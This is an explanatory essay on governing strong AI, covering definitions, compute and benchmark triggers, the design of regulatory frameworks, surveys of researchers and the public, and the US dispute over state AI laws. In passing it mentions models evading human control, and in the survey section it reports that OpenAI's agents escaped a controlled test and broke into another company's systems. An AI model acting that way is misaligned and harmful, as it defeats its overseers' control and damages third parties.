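# Whether strong AI needs a governance framework, and what the framework would cover

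## What strong AI means and what a governance framework contains

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. A governance framework is a set of rules that determines whom the law covers, what they must do, who checks on them and what happens if they fail. The European Union adopted a broad AI law in 2024, and California and New York have since passed laws on the most capable models. Members of Congress, AI companies and campaigners for an outright ban have proposed their own frameworks. Most AI researchers and policy analysts surveyed on the matter say strong AI will need rules. They disagree about when it will need them and what the rules should contain, and public debate often fails to separate these questions.

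### The terms

Lawmakers are concerned with what a system can do, and in that sense "strong AI" covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is a system about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, while a superintelligence is far more capable than people across most of them. Nobody has fixed the boundary between the two, and laws and bills define both terms in different ways. Philosophers also use "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, but lawmakers don't need to settle whether that view is right.

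AGI has long been hard to define. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. It also reports that when a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, critics and defenders largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. The same year, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions and case studies, and rated systems separately on depth (how well a system performs against people) and breadth (how wide a range of tasks it covers). They also argued that a system can qualify as AGI if it has the potential to replace human labour, even if nobody has deployed it, since legal or ethical limits may keep a capable system off the market. Including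 undeployed systems matters to regulators who want to act before release.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so some model always fits the term, whether or not strong AI ever arrives. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, limit the term to highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples of such abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. They chose the word "could" because many of the precautions they recommend have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

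Finally, recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing more capable AI systems with less and less human work. In the full form, an AI would design its successor without human help. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in mid-2026 that this had not happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### How capable the best systems were in late 2026

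By late 2026 the best systems were very strong on tasks with checkable answers and weaker on work that calls for judgment. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of standard tests, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But when Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the group's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The closest outside look at AI research itself is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The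 Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It gave little weight to staff polls in which people claimed to work up to 12 times as fast. People still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant. In a small pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants who used the model Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with an older model, Opus 4.6. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

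### Why a law needs a measurable stand-in

None of these results settles whether strong AI has arrived, and lawmakers cannot wait for researchers to agree. A law needs a trigger, a measurable condition that brings a developer or model under a rule, and developers must be able to tell in advance whether it applies to them. "Matches human ability across most intellectual work" does not let them do so, because a lawyer could cite index scores to argue that Fable 5.2 qualifies or Hong's results to argue that it does not.

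*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts legal definitions by what brings a system under the rules: a written description, a numerical measure such as training compute, the setting in which someone uses the system, a public authority's formal designation, or the kind of content the system produces. Some definitions combine several of these.

A common stand-in for the capability of frontier models is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained on more than some very large amount of compute, and mentioned 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than any model had used by mid-2023. The main advantage of this measure is that developers can estimate it before training starts. But Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged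 that capability also depends on data and algorithms. METR's work at Anthropic supports this, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. If better methods keep getting more out of each operation, a fixed FLOP threshold will eventually exclude models as capable as those it once covered.

For AGI, the obvious stand-in is a set of test scores, and *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes one. A system that scored above 75% for breadth and passed tests of stability, including whether it retained what it had learned after 72 hours, would face independent safety audits. A system that scored above 90% and met stricter stability limits would face restrictions on deployment. A system that was very stable but scored only 55% for breadth would face no extra requirements. The exact numbers matter less to the proposal than the requirement to pass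 both, which makes the result harder to game.

Scores can be hard to compare, though. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. A comparison based on different numbers of tasks is tolerable in an advertisement, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who may release a product.

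Superintelligence is the hardest of the three to measure. METR grades a task by how long people take to finish it, and that scale stops working once a system does things no person could do in any reasonable time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were already getting harder to measure well before that point. A rule about superintelligence therefore has to be based on something that comes earlier, such as a compute level, a particular dangerous ability, or how much AI research is done by AI.

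### The parts of a framework

A framework has several parts besides the trigger, and drug approval is a familiar example that has all of them. In the United States, a company generally cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal medicines regulator, approves it. The right-hand column lists the counterparts for frontier AI, drawn largely from Anderljung and colleagues and from *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a later paper on how specific frontier AI rules should be.

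| Part | US drug approval | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies developing medicines | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | A plan to test a new drug on people, or to sell it | A threshold such as training compute or a tested capability |
| Duties | Staged trials, full results to the regulator, reports of side effects | Risk assessments, security against theft, incident reports |
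| Checker | FDA reviewers and inspectors | A government body or outside evaluators |
| Enforcer | The FDA, with the courts behind it | A supervisory authority |
| Sanction | Refusal or withdrawal of approval, seizure, fines, prosecution | Public naming, fines, loss of a licence |

The parts of a framework depend on each other. If no one checks whether a developer meets its duties, there is only the developer's word to go on, and a checker with no enforcer can do little more than publish its findings. METR's work at Anthropic shows that even publication can be limited. Anthropic invited METR in and kept the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that this made METR's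 work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He may well be right, and FDA reviewers also keep trade secrets from the public. But METR saw what Anthropic chose to show it and had no power to refuse anything, whereas FDA reviewers are legally entitled to see the trial data and their agency can refuse approval.

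### An early template

*Frontier AI Regulation* was an early attempt to design a complete governance framework for AI. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They started from three difficulties. First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning, either during training or after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to new tools. Second, people can often defeat the safeguards in a released model. Third, models can spread beyond their developer's control. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to LLaMa, a language model, and within a week users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on several websites. Once strangers have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them the way a regulator can recall a bad drug.

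For these reasons Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to cover development as well as release, and they proposed three building blocks. The first is a process in which developers, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives write safety standards and keep revising them. The second is registration and reporting, along with audits and whistleblower protection, so that regulators can see what developers are building. The third is a way to secure compliance, which could range from voluntary certification, to an authority that can issue fines, to licensing. They suggested that the initial standards require risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts, release decisions based on the assessed risk, and monitoring after release.

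A licence to release a model would work much like drug approval. The paper compares a licence to develop one to aviation rules in the United States, which require a special certificate before anyone may test an experimental aircraft. It argues that licensing is justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and milder measures look inadequate. It also warns that rules made too early could be based on a poor understanding of the technology and become hard to change, burden safety research, and strengthen the companies already in the lead.

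Lawmakers have since enacted more of the reporting block than of the others. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of their largest general-purpose models and to report serious incidents, and the California and New York laws also require reports of safety incidents. Standards remain less binding. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, though developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. To enforce compliance, all three laws provide for fines after a breach, but none requires developers to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier model.

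### Three things "consensus" can mean

Someone who says there is a consensus on governing strong AI may mean that strong AI needs rules, that it needs them now, or that the rules should have particular contents. *Frontier AI Regulation* is more confident about the first claim than the other two. It expects government involvement to be necessary, but warns that licensing the AI of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It offers options for what the rules could contain, and concedes that its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for regulatory use. A note under the list of names says that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim in the paper.

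Whether strong AI needs rules now, and not just eventually, depends on how soon it will come and whether legislating too early does more harm than legislating too late. Someone who expects it in forty years can consistently accept that rules are needed but not that they are urgent. The evidence does not settle how soon strong AI will come. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress over the following twelve months, though Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing.

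People who agree that strong AI needs a governance framework may still disagree about what it should contain. Someone who mainly fears criminals misusing a released model has reason to want checks at release. Someone who fears that a model will be stolen, or will escape control inside the company, will think a check at release comes too late. Others worry most about a few firms gaining too much power, and may oppose a licence that only those firms could afford. Since AGI has no settled definition, two people who both say it needs rules may also be picturing quite different systems.

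Experts can agree that strong AI needs rules but disagree about which rules and when to adopt them. Suppose 90 of 100 experts say strong AI needs rules. Thirty of them want licences, thirty want audits and public reports, and thirty want only liability after harm has occurred. Half of each group would wait until someone has demonstrated a dangerous capability. A survey that asked only about the need for rules would record 90% agreement, but no single scheme would have more than 15 experts ready to adopt it today.

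## What surveys of AI researchers and policy experts have found

AI researchers have answered many surveys about how capable AI will become and how much harm it could do, but few about whether the law should govern it. When pollsters have asked about regulation directly, a majority has wanted more of it, but not a large enough majority to call a consensus. Most researchers also want more safety research. They are split almost evenly over whether AI should advance faster or slower, and they disagree about which dangers matter most. The largest surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how opinion has changed since.

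### Support for regulation

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has put the question most directly. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it surveyed 1,013 US-based AI experts, identified from AI conference programmes, in the second half of 2024. Pew asked whether they worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or that it would not go far enough. "Not far enough" was the answer of 56%, almost the same share as among US adults (58%). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) interpret Pew's results as a shared desire for more regulation. That interpretation is fair, but 56% is a modest majority. Pew also asked about AI in general, so an expert who answered "not far enough" may have been thinking of deepfakes or hiring software rather than strong AI.

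Opposition to regulation looks rare. In 2023 the news site Axios, the polling firm Generation Lab and Syracuse University surveyed 213 computer science professors at leading US universities, and only about one in six thought that governments should not or could not regulate AI. That figure includes people who think regulation is futile as well as people who oppose it, so the share of opponents must have been smaller.

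Almost all of the 350 foreign policy experts in a Council on Foreign Relations survey agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI, according to *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026. They disagreed about almost everything else, including how the most advanced capabilities will spread by 2035. The survey is good evidence that these experts are dissatisfied with governments, but weaker evidence that they support legislation, because someone who thinks governments are falling behind could conclude either that they should legislate at once or that they would legislate badly.

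O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked about regulation indirectly in a survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Almost all agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people, and two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Both statements assume some form of accountability, but the responses to them don't show how many of the researchers would vote for a licensing law.

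### Safety research and the pace of development

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has polled researchers who publish at top AI venues since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published in six conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

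About 72% of respondents to an AI Impacts survey wanted more or much more AI safety research. AI Impacts also asked them which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one.

Since 72% of respondents want more safety research and only 34% prefer a slower pace, at least 38% want more safety research without wanting AI to slow down. The 72% figure therefore doesn't measure support for pacing, meaning deliberate limits on how fast AI advances, though it is often read that way.

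The pace question is also a poor measure of support for regulation. AI Impacts asked which pace would make people optimistic, but did not ask whether governments should enforce it. A researcher might want faster progress along with mandatory incident reports, or slower progress through voluntary restraint, without any law.

Researchers' opinions on the pace of AI development have barely changed overall. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*, about 35% of respondents in the 2023 round wanted a slower pace, a similar share wanted a faster one, and 27% were content with the current pace. In that round, three times as many people chose "much faster" as "much slower". However, Portfolio reports that the "much slower" group grew from 5% to 9% by the end of 2024.

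Most of the growth in support for safety research came before ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. In 2016, 47% of researchers in the first AI Impacts survey wanted the field to give safety more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey by Zhang and colleagues of 524 people who had published at top machine-learning conferences, reported 68%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey the figure was 70%, and about a third of all respondents wanted "much more".

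These numbers are hard to turn into policy because of how the question was worded. Zhang and colleagues described AI safety broadly, as work on making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, and hardly any engineer opposes robustness. They also asked how much priority safety should get "relative to today", a baseline that changes over time. If the field does more safety research each year and 70% still want more, the amount they want has grown even though the percentage has not.

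Newer evidence on researchers' views about the pace of AI development is thin. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes an online poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in the first nine days of October 2026. Nearly 40% thought that developers should slow work on the most advanced systems. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Yet almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI. This may well be the same poll, since the shares choosing "slow" and "stop" could add up to more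 than half if these were separate answers.

Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, so the difference between the Cybernews figure and the 34% that AI Impacts found two years earlier could reflect either a real shift or sampling error. Nobody has published a large survey of researchers conducted since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into another company's systems.

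The clearest evidence against a ban comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, ran for its 2025 presidential panel report on the future of AI research. It surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and about 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety and control mechanisms exist. Some of them might accept a halt with a more modest condition for ending it, because "full" is a very high bar. But the result rules out any claim that the field as a whole wanted to stop in 2025.

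The same people did care how companies develop AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues, who summarise the AAAI survey, note that 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. According to the AAAI report, 82% thought that AGI developed by private companies should be publicly owned. Public ownership would go much further than the laws that California, New York and the EU have passed. Many researchers seem willing to accept drastic control over AGI once it exists, but not a halt to the research that leads to it.

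### Disagreement over which dangers matter most

Researchers' fears affect which rules they would want, and survey results on those fears seem to conflict. O'Donovan and colleagues asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe. AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports that the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and that 51% of respondents answered 10% or more.

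The two findings are compatible, as Portfolio also points out. A person can put the chance of a disaster at 10% and still worry most about something else.

O'Donovan and colleagues treat their 3% as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term and speculative dangers, and they want policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public. But they sorted the answers into 51 categories, and even the largest, malicious use, reached only 10.6%. Misuse came next at 9.9%, then misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Alignment and control had a separate category, at 4.0%, and there were smaller ones for advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety fears. Adding all of these to existential risk gives 12% at most, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. So fears about powerful AI itself are about as common as fears about malicious use, but nearly nine in ten researchers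 named something else.

Researchers report much more concern about every risk when they answer closed questions. When AI Impacts showed them a list of scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern. 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said it of powerful AI with badly set goals. In both surveys, researchers worried more about what people do with AI than about AI acting on its own. The surveys found different levels of concern about AI acting on its own mainly because one gave researchers a list and the other asked them to write their own answers.

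Policy specialists' views vary just as widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative. In a Delphi study, participants give anonymous ratings over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing how others reasoned. This one ran three rounds in late 2025 with researchers, advisers and governance specialists from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

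The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. That definition is broad enough to include a single cyberattack that kills no one but causes enough financial loss. Even assuming cost-effective countermeasures, the experts put five risks above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and the centralisation of power.

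Each expert then picked three top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top concern drew only about twice the share expected by chance. The Delphi method gives people repeated opportunities to converge, which makes this spread stronger evidence of disagreement.

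The panel's answers about responsibility showed more of a pattern. The panel assigned responsibility mainly to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable.

### What companies should do and what the law should require

*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The survey invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They rated their agreement with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. On several statements, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly. These included assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, letting outsiders audit models, restricting how people may use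 them, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

In a group of 51, 98% is everyone except one person. This is the closest any survey of AI experts has come to unanimity. The result does not support the case for legislation, although campaigners and officials are bound to quote it as if it did.

Every statement was about the companies, so an expert could agree with one and still oppose a law requiring the practice. A surgeon may believe that every hospital should review its failed operations each week but oppose a statute requiring it, because the statute would freeze one form of review or because inspectors would end up checking the minutes of meetings instead of the quality of care. Similarly, an AI expert might agree that companies should allow outside audits but doubt that any government has the staff to supervise them. Another might want audits of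 the three largest developers but worry about what the cost would do to smaller ones.

A law also needs details that a statement of good practice can leave out. "Companies should commission outside audits" states a duty, but it doesn't specify how large a developer must be before the duty applies, who may act as auditor, whether the auditor may see everything, or what happens after a bad result. Two people who strongly agree with the statement can disagree about each of these details, which are what legislatures debate. Some of the GovAI statements did involve governments, such as one about reporting safety incidents to them, but even there the respondents endorsed a practice without choosing whether it should be voluntary or compulsory.

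GovAI's result is still useful. If nearly everyone in the field thinks a practice is sensible, a lawmaker who requires it can expect fewer technical objections, and a company that refuses it will be expected to explain why.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar preference for professional self-restraint. A strong majority of their respondents thought that machine-learning institutions should review research for possible harms before publishing it, which a laboratory or conference can do without any law. To shape AI in the public interest, respondents trusted international and scientific organisations more than most Western technology companies, in which they had moderate trust, and they had little trust in national militaries. Researchers who trust scientific bodies more than companies have grounds to prefer a framework that relies on outside evaluation over one that relies on a company's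 own report.

Few survey questions cover what companies should be allowed to do, but one on training data shows that agreement falls as a rule gets more specific. O'Donovan and colleagues found that only a quarter of researchers would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted some constraint, such as requiring companies to get creators' explicit permission or to let them opt out. Less than half of both academics (47%) and industry researchers (43%) favored requiring explicit permission.

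Most of the same researchers also wanted advanced AI models to be open source. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define that term, which people use loosely, but it usually includes publishing a model's weights. A framework that requires developers to guard weights against theft would forbid this for the most capable models. A majority in favor of "more regulation" can therefore include many people who would object to one of the basic duties in frontier AI proposals.

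### Who answers, and how the wording affects the result

The results of all these surveys depend on who chose to reply. The table counts only the responses each team analysed, so its response rates are lower than some of the published ones. O'Donovan and colleagues, for example, report 7.6% because they count everyone who started the survey.

| Survey | Fielded | Invited | Answers analysed | Share of invitations |
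|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | 8% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the previous AI Impacts round | October 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | about 14% |
| Schuett and colleagues (GovAI) | 2023 | 92 | 51 | 55% |

A low response rate biases a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, and researchers who are worried about AI may be more likely to reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested estimating the effect by assuming that researchers concerned about risk are three times as likely to reply as others. The same test can be applied to the 72% of respondents who want more safety research. If a share *s* of respondents supports something, and supporters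 are *k* times as likely to reply, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). True support for more safety research would then be 46% if *k* is 3 and 56% if *k* is 2. It would fall below half only if supporters were more than about 2.6 times as likely to reply.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to doubt a skew of that size, all drawn from the 2023 round. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Most respondents were paid around $50 each, which should attract people with no particular stake in the subject. About 95% of those who began answering reached the end, so the questions on extinction did not drive people away. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had given the matter little or very little thought, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or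 something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

This last check is the strongest, since people who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to have answered a survey because of it. But AI Impacts ran it on the extinction question, and nobody has shown that the answers on safety research or pace would hold up equally well. Differences in response rates also caused smaller distortions. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, and they were more worried than average, so their underrepresentation would make the published risk figures slightly too low.

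Researchers inside the leading AI companies are harder to reach. AI Impacts probably has too few of them on its list, because their employers publish less and less at the venues from which it draws names. More than three-quarters of the respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues worked in universities or research organisations. The gap matters because company researchers know the newest systems best and also have the most to lose from strict rules. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI. By contrast, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that conducted the interviews, found people through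 its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. Open letters are even weaker evidence, because a list of signatures cannot show how many people declined to sign.

GovAI chose all 92 people it invited to its survey, and an organisation that studies AI governance will naturally think of experts who take governance seriously. More than half of those invited replied, a far higher rate than in any of the large surveys, so the survey is good evidence of the invited group's views but limited evidence of AI researchers' views at large. The same caution applies to the Millennium Project's expert study of how to govern AGI internationally.

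Wording can matter as much as selection. Many people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, especially if agreeing has no downside. GovAI's 50 statements were all worded in the same direction and mentioned no downsides, so this tendency probably accounts for some of the agreement. The Pew and AAAI questions that made people choose between two goods or two dangers are less prone to this effect. That helps explain why they produced 56% and 77% instead of 98%.

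The AI Impacts survey has the most striking example of how much a question's wording can change the answer. The researchers it surveyed gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to how AI Impacts frames its survey questions and to its links with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on extinction risk. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, arguing that a single number hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are rough, but replies that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway and that the guesses of thousands of informed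 people are worth having. Both sides have a point, but the dispute is mostly about forecasts of extinction. The case for safety research does not depend on those forecasts, and the split over pace would look much the same if AI Impacts had never asked about extinction.

### How public opinion compares

The public is more hostile to AI than researchers are, and more willing to slow it down. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September 2026. In the poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Most wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards. When asked to choose, 73% put safe and responsible development ahead of keeping the US in the lead, while 23% chose keeping the lead.

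A week earlier, between 13 and 15 September, the London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% favoured a pause in AI development and 31% thought it should continue unabated. Opposition to a pause was more than twice as high as opposition to a slowdown in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, most likely because "pause" sounds more severe than "slow down". Both polls were also taken at an unusual time. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies themselves calling for a slowdown.

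The Future of Life Institute found even stronger views when it polled 2,000 US adults in 2025. About 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. The institute chose the questions and had an interest in the outcome, because it campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence. However, its figure for regulation is close to what Reuters/Ipsos found on putting safety before speed, and Reuters does not campaign for such restrictions.

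Researchers and the public differ most over the benefits of AI. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 9% of researchers thought the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey of the British public. More than a third of the British respondents doubted that AI could have any positive effect on people's lives, while fewer than 1% of researchers did. Pew found a similar gap in the United States, where 56% of experts and 17% of adults expected AI to be good for the country over the next twenty years. Yet the two groups gave nearly identical answers on regulation. Most of the experts who want the government to do more are therefore unlikely to be pessimistic about AI, and a law that treated it mainly as a threat could lose their support.

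## The dispute over when rules become necessary

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from “limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating” AI for ten years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Senate removes state AI regulation ban opposed by Sen. Maria Cantwell*. More than 1,000 bills were then moving through state legislatures, and Tene writes in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that the ban would have stopped them all. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, made the ban their top priority and that two White House technology advisers supported it. A Senate committee linked the ban to $500 million of new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big,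 Beautiful Bill'*.

A handful of Republicans rebelled against the ban, arguing that it would let deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). One of them, Senator Marsha Blackburn, worked out a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws. The deal collapsed during an all-night session, and Blackburn joined Democrats in proposing to delete the clause. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* notes that only Thom Tillis voted no.

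The margin overstates how much the senators agreed. If Tillis cast the only vote against, Cruz voted to remove the ban he had been trying to save. The objections on record were mostly about children, deepfakes, jobs and states' powers, and hardly any concerned strong AI. The vote is good evidence that almost no senator would defend a ban on state laws with no federal law in their place, but not that 99 senators wanted special rules for AI in 2025.

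Five months later President Trump moved against the state laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for a single, “minimally burdensome” national standard. A president cannot repeal state laws, so Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He gave the commerce secretary 90 days to list the most onerous ones, and states on that list would lose access to part of their federal broadband funding. He also told his advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

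Trump argued partly from timing, writing that the United States was still in the earliest days of a technological revolution and in a race with adversaries. He also wrote that fifty sets of rules would be hardest on start-ups. He accepted that AI needs some rules, but he issued his order against the state laws before any national standard existed, so it would leave fewer rules in force until Congress acted.

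### How the question of timing arose

In 2016 experts mostly thought that general rules for AI should wait. That September, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Its panel of 17 experts considered attempts to regulate AI in general misguided, because AI is not any one thing and its risks differ from field to field. They saw no imminent threat to humankind and advised governments to acquire technical expertise first. A month later the White House's science council reported that the people who had answered its call for comments also thought broad regulation inadvisable "at this time".

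That reasoning suited the systems of 2016. A program that played Go could not also write a phishing email, so it made sense to leave medical AI to medical regulators and self-driving cars to transport regulators. A general-purpose model can be used in all of these fields, and no sector's regulator is clearly responsible for it until someone has chosen a use. AI100 has also changed its position. Its second report, published in 2021, says it has become urgent to take the risks of AI seriously.

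The underlying problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that people can still change a technology's course while it is young, but they do not yet know enough about its effects to say how. By the time they know, companies and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. Social media is a recent example. Many people now worry that it harms children, but the platforms are so widespread that there is no simple regulatory fix, as the economist Joshua Gans observes in the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*. Collingridge advised regulators to prefer choices that are easy to correct, rather than concluding that they should act early or late.

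The International AI Safety Report, which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in January 2025, describes a sharper version of Collingridge's dilemma that it calls the evidence dilemma. AI can gain new abilities faster than researchers can study them. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave them unprepared or with no time to respond. In Collingridge's account, regulators lose power gradually as people come to depend on a technology, while in the report's version they may lose it between one model and the next.

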